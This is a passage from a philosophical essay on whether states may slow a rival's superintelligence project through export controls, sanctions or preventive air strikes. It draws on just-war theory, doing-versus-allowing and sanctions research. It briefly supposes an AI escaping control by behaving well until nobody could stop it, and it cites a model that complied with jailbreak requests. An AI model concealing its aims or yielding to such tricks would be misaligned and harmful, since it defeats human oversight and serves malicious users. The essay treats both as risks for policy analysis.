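Suppose the patient in C dies when B retaliates against a base near her home. Cancer was killing her before A did anything, but no missile was heading for her town until A attacked. Most of the examples above involve falls and illnesses rather than a second government's decision, so they don't settle how to divide the blame between A and B. Still, A cannot say that it merely let the war happen, because it helped start it.

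Supporters of a strike might compare A to the bystander in the trolley problem. Many people think it is permissible for her to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. But A would be creating a new danger rather than redirecting an existing one, and the original danger may return when B rebuilds.

Even the bystander may turn the trolley only if doing so saves more lives than it takes. Frances Kamm asks us to imagine five people on each track. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, the bystander would be free to turn the trolley, but it seems clear that she must not. By the same reasoning, A may not replace the danger from B's AI with an equally large danger of war. The strike would have to make people in C considerably safer, and A would have to know enough about both dangers to be sure that it would.

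Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander case, later decided that turning the trolley was wrong. She argued that few of us would turn it onto ourselves, so we are not entitled to turn it onto a stranger. Other philosophers reject this because a sacrifice may be morally permissible even if it could not be required of us. But people in C could reasonably ask A's government whether it would still attack if all the retaliation fell on A's own cities.

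A has a stronger reason to act if it helped to create the danger, perhaps by selling B the chips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. If she says nothing, she will have killed him, which an ordinary bystander who stayed silent would not have done. Jason Hanna's version of the case suggests that she must warn him even if that means leaving five strangers to drown.

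But suppose she can deliver the warning only by driving over an unconscious man on a narrow mountain road. It seems wrong for her to do this, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Similarly, A's past sales would give it a stronger duty to stop B's project, but would not entitle it to sacrifice people in C to do so.

### Claims on a dangerous project

Barnett's surgeon endangers only a patient who has agreed to the operation. Another commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Barnett was assuming the cure could be developed without serious damage to other people, which was what the two sides disagreed about. Suppose instead that the surgeon is about to use a gas that could leak and kill everyone in the hospital. If a nurse stops him at gunpoint, the patient may die, but the patient had no right to an operation that put everyone else in such danger. People who fear superintelligence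 can make the same argument about B's cures.

This reply answers much of the complaint about lost cures, if B's project really is that dangerous. Barnett's opponent came close to it in saying that patients have no right to the results of scientists' work, except perhaps where public money has paid for it. It would be strange if patients gained that right because the work also endangered other people.

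But danger alone doesn't cancel a claim. An ambulance speeding through a town puts pedestrians at some risk, yet a man who blocks its way can't tell the dying passenger that she had no right to such a dangerous journey. The reply works only if B's project is dangerous enough to be wrong. Barnett thinks the risk is low, so in his view B's project is like the ambulance's journey.

The reply also covers only the benefits that depend on the danger. If B's data centre also runs ordinary medical software that hospitals in C already rely on, their patients keep their claim to it even though B is building something reckless in the same building. The reply does not address the risk of war either, since the surgeon's patient may have no right to the operation but still has a right not to be shot by the nurse.

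People's moral opinion of an act can also affect whether they describe it as doing or allowing, as experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues found. Someone who already thinks a pause is wrong may therefore see it as doing harm, like a gunman in an operating theatre, while someone who favours it may see it as failing to help, like a scientist retiring a little early.

### Compared with what?

A's defenders can also argue that people use the wrong baseline. The patient is worse off than if B had succeeded, but no worse off than if B had never started. In that case she would have died of cancer, and nobody would have been to blame.

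Some invented figures show how much depends on this choice. The patient has a 20 per cent chance of surviving with ordinary treatment. B's project has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and, if it does not, a 30 per cent chance of curing her in time. Her neighbour is healthy. Either sabotage or bombing would end the project for good. Sabotage carries no risk of war, but bombing carries a 5 per cent chance of a war that would kill both women.

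| Chance of surviving | No project | Project continues | A sabotages it | A bombs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 20% | 40% | 20% | 19% |
| Her neighbour | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

Whether the patient has a complaint depends on what we compare the sabotage with. Compared with a world in which the project never existed, it harmed neither woman. Compared with what would have happened if A had done nothing, it lowered the patient's chances by 20 percentage points and raised her neighbour's by 10.

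Using a world without B's project as the baseline does not help A defend bombing. That world would also have no war over the project, so bombing leaves both women worse off by comparison. A can say that the neighbour is safer than she would have been if B had carried on, but that means giving up the baseline A used to answer the patient's complaint.

Kamm thinks we should normally compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. On that view, we have to count everything B's project might have done, including killing the patient. The patient has then lost an uncertain prospect that was better than the one she has left, but not a guaranteed cure.

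A's defenders might answer that we should leave the project out because B had no right to run it. When the police recover stolen money that a thief was about to give to charity, the charity gets less than it would have, but we would not say that the police harmed it. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on B's project being wrong, so it adds little to the claim that nobody is entitled to the benefits of such a project.

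Bostrom objects that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, because people would still die from age and disease, and other new technologies may threaten everyone. He reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This is relevant to which world we should hope for, but it doesn't make a country that declines to build superintelligence responsible for deaths from old age, just as B isn't responsible for the deaths that occurred before its project began.

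The choice of baseline can also sway people who don't notice they are choosing one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two ways of treating a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one treatment would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Only 22 per cent chose it in another group, who read the same result described as 400 deaths. Some critics have concluded that our belief in a difference between doing and allowing harm may rest only on this dislike of losses.

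Kamm has a good answer to them. In her example, you are driving five healthy people to hospital for an antidote before a plague of poisonous snakes arrives, and one healthy person is blocking the road. All six stand to lose their lives, so the case doesn't set losses against missed gains, yet running over the one to save the five still seems wrong. This supports the complaint about war, since people in C are healthy bystanders in A's way, but it lends little support to the complaint about cures. The philosopher Camilla Colombo suggests that our sense of doing and allowing is less reliable when a case is unusual or when we know few of its details, and both are true of a cure that nobody has discovered yet.

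### What counts as abstaining

If Foot is right, A could sabotage B's project and truthfully say that it only allowed patients in C to die. But A could not also claim that it had only abstained, because B is not free to build while A is destroying its work.

A abstains when it limits its own AI development. The only other policy that can count as abstaining is refusing to sell chips to B, and only while the chips are A's own and B can buy or make others. A is no longer abstaining if it disables chips B already owns or pressures other countries to refuse B too. Sabotage, bombing and threats are never abstaining, however dangerous B's project may be.

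## Sanctions and export controls: declining to trade or coercing

Restricting what a rival can buy is the only means governments regularly use to hold back its AI. The United States has done this to China since October 2022. Withholding only its own chips would be close to simply declining to trade, but the American rules now also cover chips that foreign companies make, own and rent to one another.

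### Whose chips the rules cover

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, revised controls the bureau had introduced on 7 October 2022. Under these controls, American companies need a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and for years the bureau normally refused to grant one. The limits on machines matter because China could otherwise respond to a chip shortage by building its own factories.

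Most AI chips sold by American companies are made abroad, largely by TSMC in Taiwan. The United States controls their export through the foreign direct product rule, which puts a foreign-made product under American export law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. TSMC may therefore need an American licence to make an AI chip for a Chinese customer, even if the customer designed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, published in December 2024, extended this method to more foreign-made goods, including chipmaking equipment.

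The United States has also pressed its allies to restrict exports. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and after American lobbying the Dutch government never let it ship one to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted some older kinds of equipment too. The December 2024 rule then exempted both countries from much of its foreign reach because they had their own controls. A government could therefore shield its companies from much of the rule by passing the restrictions Washington wanted.

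The United States has loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* took effect in January 2026, officials have decided case by case whether companies may sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar or weaker chips. A seller may ship China at most half as many chips as it has shipped to American customers, and must show that its sales to China will not delay any American order.

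In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule covering chips that never enter China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is roughly 760 Nvidia H200s, based on Nvidia's published specifications. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the user is an American company.

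A Malaysian company that bought a thousand H200s last year would need the US government's permission to rent them to a Chinese AI laboratory, even though neither company is American and the Malaysian one owns the chips. This is because the rule also covers changes in how an owner uses its chips. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers got 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

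The US government could answer that a seller may attach conditions to a sale. If a gunsmith sells a rifle on condition that the buyer never lends it to a certain neighbour, he has not coerced the neighbour. This defence is fair if the Malaysian company accepted the condition when it bought the chips. It is much weaker if the US government announced the condition afterwards, and weaker still if the only American contribution was a machine in the factory where someone else made the chips. Refusing to deal becomes interference when the US government blocks a deal between two foreign parties over goods it does not own and did not sell on those terms.

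By that standard, the controls as a whole are coercive prevention, although some parts, taken alone, are only a refusal to sell. China's Commerce Ministry makes a similar complaint in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), where its spokesperson accuses Washington of having "arbitrarily interfered" in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries.

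### China's reply

China has its own export controls on minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. It accounts for 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Most of its strictest measures are on hold under a trade truce with the United States.

| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
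|---|---|
| Ban on sending the United States gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with tighter checks on graphite (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on sending American military users any goods with both civilian and military uses (December 2024) | In force |
| Licences for exports of several rare earths (April 2025) | Left out of the November 2025 suspensions |
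| Controls on products containing even traces of certain rare earths (October 2025) | Suspended until January 2027 |

The first date comes from *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), a report on the ministry's decision by the state news agency Xinhua. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the military ban remains. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the ministry had announced no change to the rare-earth licences when it suspended other measures.

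China's October 2025 controls resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) reports that a trace of Chinese material could bring a product under Chinese control. The controls also applied to foreign companies exporting materials of Chinese origin, so Beijing was claiming authority over deals between foreigners while condemning Washington for doing the same. China's conduct doesn't make the American rules any fairer to a Malaysian company, which may now have to satisfy both governments.

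This dispute has already affected third countries. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the licences China imposed in April 2025 disrupted supplies and threatened factory production in Europe as well as the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, passes on reports that South-East Asian data centres with Chinese customers are trying to sell their chips and that banks have frozen related loans. These companies belong to C, as defined earlier.

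### Slowing a rival while speeding up

A government might deny its rival chips because it believes nobody should build superintelligence yet. Washington gives other reasons. The January rule refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and some of its conditions are there to keep China's computing capacity from overtaking America's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, pairs national security with a promise to promote American technology around the world. ("Super intelligence" here is just the bureau's name for advanced AI.)

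The think tanks and companies that support the controls mostly want a lead too. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, recommends keeping the most powerful computing in the United States and its closest allies while offering other partners less advanced computing. She wants to deny China military advantages and "crowd out" its technological influence. She warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage them to buy elsewhere.

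In *2028* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese laboratories, makes the most explicit case for an American lead. It argues that tighter controls could put American AI 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Its main reason for wanting this lead is that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI for repression at home and military advantage abroad. Its supporting argument is about safety, since it expects companies to skip precautions and governments to avoid regulating if the two countries are level. It also notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

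A lead could make AI safer if the leader used it for safety research, as Bostrom suggests, but the lead would then shrink. In the 2028 Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". The company writes that this would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but it doesn't propose using that time to slow down.

In the earlier example of the block of flats, this is like a man who takes his neighbour's explosives and then makes his own. The other residents may be slightly safer if he is more careful than his neighbour, and Anthropic argues that American laboratories are more careful. It cites a test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common trick for getting round safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models. That is a good reason to worry about criminals using Chinese AI, but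 poor evidence about who would keep control of a superintelligence.

The United States therefore can't call its controls restraint while it races to develop AI itself. It may have another justification, such as preventing repression or a shift in military power, but it would have to defend the controls on that basis. A country that accepted the same limits on its own chips, as the MIRI draft requires of its signatories, would have a much better claim to restraint.

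### Whether anyone has a right to another's trade

Defenders of export controls often say that nobody has a right to trade with an unwilling partner. On this view, China was never entitled to Nvidia's chips, so it loses nothing of its own when America withholds them.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) distinguishes two cases. A man who owns the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, because without him other people could have drunk from it. A researcher who invents a drug and refuses to sell it except on his own terms leaves nobody worse off than if he had never invented it. American chips are more like the drug. They exist because companies in several countries spent decades working out how to make them.

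Nozick's researcher, however, withholds only his own drug. If he also threatened to ruin any chemist who sold patients a similar one, he could no longer say he had merely declined to help. Likewise, the claim that nobody has a right to our trade cannot justify stopping the Dutch from trading with China, because the Dutch were willing to trade.

The argument is also incomplete when a government uses it about its own companies. Nvidia wanted to sell and Chinese companies wanted to buy, so the unwilling party was the American government. Governments often limit trade in weapons and poisons, but they normally have to point to some danger. In *Economic Statecraft* (2018), the philosopher Cécile Fabre accepts that sanctions interfere with people's freedom to trade, but argues that states may use economic pressure to protect basic human rights, within limits set by the harm it does to the innocent.

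If B's project might kill everyone, an argument like Fabre's could easily support denying B chips, and even stopping others from supplying them. It could also support controls on chips used for the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang, an example Anthropic mentions. But it doesn't support a policy of staying ahead for its own sake.

### Sanctions as siege

The strongest moral criticism of sanctions concerns much broader ones than those aimed at AI development. In *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), the philosopher Joy Gordon compares them with siege warfare. An army that surrounds a city cuts off food from everyone inside. The commander and his soldiers eat first, so the old, the sick and small children are the first to die, though they did the least to cause the war. Gordon argues that broad sanctions work the same way and so violate the just-war rule against attacking civilians,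 even without armed force.

She was writing while the United Nations embargo on Iraq, imposed in 1990, was still in place. Iraqis suffered badly under it, but critics were wrong when they said, as they often did, that it had killed half a million children. Later surveys found no such rise in child deaths, and researchers concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the data behind the claim.

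James Pattison defends some sanctions in *The Morality of Sanctions* (2015), arguing that not all are indiscriminate and that governments imposing them need not intend civilians to suffer. He also says sanctions should be compared with what a government would otherwise do. If the alternative is a war, or standing by during a massacre, sanctions that harm some innocent people may be the least bad choice. This argument helps A only if it would otherwise be right to go to war or doing nothing would be very dangerous, so Pattison's defence, like Fabre's, depends on how great the threat from B is.

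Better evidence on the harm sanctions do to people appeared in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025. Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates by age group in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, in years with and without sanctions. Countries under sanctions tend to have other problems already, so the researchers used several statistical methods to separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of those problems. In one, they weighted the comparison countries to resemble the sanctioned ones. They also checked whether changes in sanctions came before changes in deaths.

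One study estimated that unilateral sanctions, meaning those imposed without the UN, were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (95 per cent confidence interval 368,000 to 761,000). That is close to the study's figure for deaths from armed conflict. American and economic sanctions had the largest effects, and children under five accounted for about half the deaths. The study found no statistically clear effect from UN sanctions.

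The estimate deserves to be taken seriously, but the exact figure is uncertain. Governments don't impose sanctions at random. A country may suffer a coup, a currency collapse and American sanctions within a few months, and no statistical method can fully separate their effects. Death records are also poor in many of the countries that matter most. Weisbrot co-directs a Washington think tank that has long criticised American sanctions. That doesn't justify dismissing the work, but it is a reason for other teams to repeat it.

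Broad sanctions kill mainly by making a country poorer. Its government loses the revenue that paid for clinics and clean water, and importers struggle to buy food and medicine, even when the sanctions formally exempt those goods. A ban on one kind of chip, such as the H200, does none of this to a country as large as China. Chinese patients may wait longer for a drug that AI would have helped to discover, but that delays a new benefit without taking away food or medical care they already have.

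So the Lancet study gives very little reason to oppose current chip controls, but it matters a great deal for the sanctions that might follow them. The MIRI draft lists sanctions among the milder steps to try before force, but if A cut a defiant country off from world trade, the sanctions could kill more people than an air strike on a data centre.

Broad sanctions have to change a government's mind, which they often fail to do. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted about a third of cases as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had re-examined 40 cases that an earlier edition counted as successes, and agreed on only five. Chip controls can work without changing a government's mind, because a laboratory that cannot get chips develops AI more slowly regardless.

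### What the chip controls have achieved

Export controls have clearly made chips scarcer in China. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, saying that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

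Yet Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", in an essay that also called the controls "incredibly successful". Anthropic attributes the small lead to smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. But with gaps that large, the controls have achieved much less than they were designed to.

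The smuggling appears to be substantial. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the gap suggests that servers are reaching China through other countries. Some are ordinary servers that can legally be sold to China, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that they contain AI chips.

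The November rule could matter more than earlier rules. According to The Straits Times, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Perfect enforcement would therefore cut China's advanced computing power by almost 40 per cent.

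Even that might not delay Chinese AI for long. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory that lost 40 per cent of its computing power could make up the loss in roughly six months. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter controls would leave America with 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, a gap that would take about 28 months to make up at the same rate. Both figures assume that algorithms improve equally fast on each side. Anthropic doubts this, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. If Anthropic is right, the delays would be longer.

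It is harder to say whether the controls have also sped up China's own chip industry. Egan cites a state fund of nearly $100 billion as a sign that China is building an alternative supply. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls and still can't make enough chips. Both may be right, since China could have started the programmes before the controls and then pursued them more urgently because of them.

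The export controls have probably slowed the second-place country by some months but have done nothing to slow the leading one, which is disappointing for someone who fears superintelligence itself.

### Chips, Taiwan and the chance of war

Export controls are less violent than air strikes, but trade restrictions have preceded wars. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut it off from American oil, by far its largest supply. Japan's leaders saw their reserves running down and attacked in December, partly to seize oilfields in the Dutch East Indies. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade keeps a state peaceful as long as it expects the trade to continue, but gives it a reason to fight while it still can if it expects to lose that trade.

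This is worrying because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan. Some Taiwanese call the industry a "silicon shield", hoping that China would not wreck factories it relies on. The more America cuts China off from those factories, the less China has to lose by wrecking them, and the more a blockade would hurt America by comparison. If Chinese leaders also believed that AI would soon give America a permanent military advantage, they might decide that waiting was more dangerous than attacking or blockading Taiwan.

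The comparison with 1941 is imperfect. Japan could pump oil from wells it captured, but China probably couldn't run TSMC's factories after an invasion, as TSMC's chairman said in 2022, because they need foreign machines, materials and software support. Japan also needed oil to continue a large war it was already fighting, whereas China can get by with fewer AI chips. The controls may also reduce the danger by weakening China's armed forces or, as Anthropic argues, by giving America a lead that deters aggression.

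So far China has answered the chip controls with trade measures and diplomacy. After the November rule, its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, then extended the pause on its gallium ban a few days before the pause was due to expire. The Straits Times quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, as saying that Beijing was being patient but had "many options". This fits Copeland's theory, since Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are still negotiating and China can hope for better access. But four years without a war is only modest evidence that the controls won't lead to one, because they leaked throughout and nobody knows how Beijing would respond if they stopped leaking.

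The new rule can also reduce A's leverage. When a Chinese laboratory rents chips in Malaysia, other governments can see roughly how many it uses and can ask the owner to switch them off. If the rule leads the laboratory to use Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre instead, A loses a peaceful way to stop a dangerous project, and the remaining ways are more likely to start a war.

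## Whether preventive force against an AI project can meet the just-war criteria

Suppose trade restrictions have failed, and A is considering an air strike on the data centre where B trains its most advanced AI. The usual conditions for starting a war were developed over centuries by theologians, lawyers and philosophers. A state must have a just cause, proper authority and a reasonable chance of success. It must have tried milder measures, and it must expect to prevent much more harm than it causes. When it attacks, it must spare civilians. Many writers add that the danger must be imminent. One air strike may not lead to a war, but it is an act of war, so A must meet the same conditions.

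A strike that failed one of the just-war criteria would not automatically be wrong. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Dipert (2006) points out that most people who aren't pacifists would accept a war that met every criterion. But he adds that nobody has argued convincingly that every criterion is necessary. Nuclear deterrence seems to violate the criteria of proportionality and chance of success, yet it has arguably worked. An attacker whose strike fails a criterion can still argue that the reason for that criterion does not apply to superintelligence.

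### The law on striking first

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars member states from using or threatening force against one another. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can authorise force in other cases. Training an AI is not an armed attack, so on the usual reading A could not lawfully bomb B's data centre, or threaten to, without the Council's permission. The ban on threats is a problem for MAIM. Dipert doubts that the Charter is so clear, since it never says that Article 51 is the only exception, but he concedes that this doesn't make preventive war clearly legal.

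The law may allow a state to strike first when an attack is imminent. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that self-defence could excuse this only if the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to *Preemption* (2010), a review of a book of essays on striking first, lawyers have kept the exception narrow for fear that governments would stretch it. A strike on a data centre that was months away from producing anything dangerous would fall far short of Webster's standard.

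Most computer sabotage is not an armed attack. Gill and Ducheine (2013), in *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, argue that a cyberattack becomes one if it causes significant injury or physical damage. They think that crippling a country's essential services for a long time could also count, but the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyberwar, were divided on this. If state A secretly spoiled state B's training run, A would probably be breaking the law against interfering in another state's affairs, but B could not lawfully respond with military force. If the sabotage wrecked the building or killed people, B might gain a right of self-defence, but A would still have none because nobody had attacked it.

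The best-known precedent is Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Israel bombed in June 1981 because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, agrees that the raid was illegal but sees a very strong case that it was legitimate. Iraq had never signed an armistice with Israel, and an official newspaper had written that the reactor was for use against "the Zionist enemy". Once the reactor was running, Israel could not have bombed it without a catastrophic release of radioactive material.

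The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, although McMahan says it caused no casualties because Israel attacked on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away. The deaths weaken his example, since he considers the absence of innocent victims an important part of it.

Even if a strike on B would be morally right, it doesn't follow that the law should permit such strikes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who share McMahan's general approach to war would leave the law much as it is, mainly for pragmatic reasons.

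### Why preventive war is so hard to justify

One objection to preventive war is that its victims have not yet done anything wrong. Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, says that a state that goes to war over a distant danger attacks soldiers who are going about legitimate business. But he finds Webster's standard of an imminent attack too strict, and instead requires a "sufficient threat": the enemy plainly intends to do harm and is actively preparing for it, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. His example is the Six Day War of 1967. Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and announced that if war came it would aim to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Israel was entitled to attack first, even though he doubts that Egypt meant to do so.

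The Oxford philosopher David Rodin thinks force is justified only if its target has already committed a wrong. In an interview with Gildea in *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence*, he imagines having an affair with a violently jealous man's wife and seeing the husband look through papers that include a letter about the affair. Even if Rodin is nearly certain that the husband will find the letter and try to kill him, he thinks it would be wrong to kill the husband first, because the husband has only looked through some papers. But if someone had switched on a machine that would kill him in a year, Rodin thinks he could act at once, since the attack would already have begun.

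McMahan is more permissive. In his example, you are about to be temporarily paralysed, and an enemy has written out a detailed plan to kill you in hospital. The police don't believe you, and no other hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill your enemy now, and therefore that a preventive war can be just in principle. He thinks it very rarely is in practice, because governments can't read each other's intentions and the soldiers they would kill usually know nothing of any plan. He also suggests that predictions about what states will do are often wrong, as last month's newspapers would show.

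Dipert puts most weight on how much the state considering preventive force can know. He wants overwhelming evidence, from sources that have proved reliable before, that an enemy attack is "all but certain". He thinks we normally wait until a danger is close because waiting brings better information. In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Vergara compares a 5 per cent chance of attack in three days with a 95 per cent chance in ten years. If a state can protect itself only by striking now, the distant but likely attack seems to be the better reason to strike. Vergara still opposes using force against uncertain threats.

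Preventive wars might also become common if everyone were allowed to fight them. For this reason David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), rejects a general right to wage them, but he makes an exception for serious threats from rogue states (roughly, militaristic states with a record of violence and a growing ability to do harm). Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), would allow preventive force only under rules that make states prove their case beforehand and answer for their actions afterwards.

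### Just cause

These writers mostly have in mind a state that may attack, which partly fits the fear that B will use its AI to dominate everyone else. But Walzer doesn't count ordinary arms-race preparations as a threat unless they break a formal or tacit limit. A government that builds powerful AI also has not shown that it means to conquer anyone.

The fear that B will lose control of its AI fits these theories much worse. B's leaders would die with everyone else, so they have no intention of causing the disaster. Luban also excludes from his exception any threat whose gravity doesn't come from the target's deliberate acts, because otherwise his doctrine would justify too many wars. Under these theories, the danger that most worries MIRI is therefore the hardest to use as a justification for war.

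A can reply that the theories have a gap because they were developed with armies in mind. B would be building the AI deliberately, even if it did not intend a disaster, and the people killed would be harmed no less than if B had meant to kill them. On McMahan's theory of liability, a person can be responsible for a threat that he never intended. Even Rodin's year-long machine might help A, because B has arguably switched the machine on if it starts a process that nobody can reliably stop.

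However, Rodin was thinking of a machine that will certainly kill unless somebody stops it, and B's project may never hurt anyone. Luban's worry about too many wars is also serious, because states often endanger their neighbours by running old nuclear reactors near a border or studying dangerous viruses. If carelessness were enough for a just cause, many countries would already have one. A can distinguish superintelligence from these cases only by how bad and how likely the disaster would be, and the likelihood is in dispute.

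A would have a better cause if B had promised not to build superintelligence and then broken its promise. Walzer would count the breach as part of the evidence that B is a threat. McMahan thinks a state can make itself liable to preventive attack by committing an offence that raises the risk of something worse. His example is Iraq, which had agreed to give up weapons of mass destruction after the 1991 Gulf War. If it had still possessed them in 2003, as the Bush administration falsely claimed, that breach might have helped to justify an attack. This is a good reason to agree on a ban before anyone threatens force, but it doesn't strengthen A's case against a country that never signed.

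### Imminence

A's best argument for acting early is that by the time an attack is visible, it may be too late for A to defend itself. Other countries can see an army massing at the border, but a superintelligence might behave well until nobody could stop it, and the training run that produced it might look from outside like all the earlier ones. Walzer's test leaves room for this argument, since he asks whether waiting would greatly increase the danger. Dipert also thinks a state may strike long before an attack if its evidence is good enough and it will have no later chance.

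The reply is that A would be using force on speculation. Israel could see that the Iraqi reactor was nearly ready, but nobody knows which training run will produce superintelligence, or whether any run using present methods will. A could therefore claim at almost any time, with equal justification, that this was the last safe moment to act.

Dipert's standard shows how much evidence A would need. Very roughly, he multiplies the probability of an attack by the harm it would do and the danger of waiting, but each of the three must also reach a minimum. He would accept slightly weaker evidence if a nation faced total destruction. But he rules out a preventive war over a threat that is only "somewhat likely", so a 10 per cent chance of extinction would not be enough.

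Even if A's leaders felt certain, that would not be enough. Dipert requires them to have been right before on the same kind of evidence, and nobody has a track record of predicting what superintelligences do.

A small chance of disaster can justify an expensive precaution, but killing people to prevent the disaster requires stronger evidence, even if that standard seems far too demanding when everyone's life is at stake. If engineers thought a dam had a 10 per cent chance of bursting, officials would be right to evacuate the valley, but they would need much better evidence before they killed the people building the dam.

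A could also use Oberdiek's view that imposing a risk is itself a wrong. On that view, the wrong is already under way, so A doesn't have to predict a future one. This is a fair answer to the imminence requirement, but it doesn't settle how much force a mere risk can justify.

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence to make the opposite mistake and dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. But a government might ignore the subject for years and then panic after a frightening incident, when it had little time to check the evidence.

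### Last resort and the chance of success

Scher and colleagues would allow air strikes only after all diplomacy has failed. But A can't be expected to negotiate for ever. In 1967 Israel relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long, while Egypt could keep its regular army at the border indefinitely. Walzer thinks this limited how long Israel was obliged to wait before attacking. Each month of talks might similarly let B move more of its work out of A's reach.

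Whether a strike is a last resort also depends on what A has offered. Rodin told Gildea that the American war on Iran in 2026 did not look necessary, because the United States could have kept to an earlier agreement that limited Iran's uranium enrichment and let inspectors in. A can't call a strike its last resort if it has refused to pause its own project in return for a pause by B. It would also need to consider some of the options that Patell and Guest mention in passing, such as deliberately keeping countries' AI capabilities in balance. A country racing to build superintelligence itself will find this condition very hard to meet.

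Even a well-aimed strike might not end the project. B may keep copies of its AI elsewhere, its researchers would still know how to make another, and it could build a new data centre. In 1953, after the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear bomb, President Eisenhower rejected attacking it. Dipert thinks Eisenhower's main reason was that a single attack could not have removed the threat permanently. Eisenhower also correctly believed, though almost all his advisers disagreed, that the Soviet leaders could be deterred.

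A's supporters can reply that the condition should not require a permanent solution. If everyone will otherwise die, even a small chance of gaining two years for safety research may be worth taking, just as a dying patient may try a drug that rarely works. But unlike the patient, A would be risking other people's lives. The condition exists to stop leaders from killing people for nothing, which becomes more likely as the chance of success falls.

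### Proportionality

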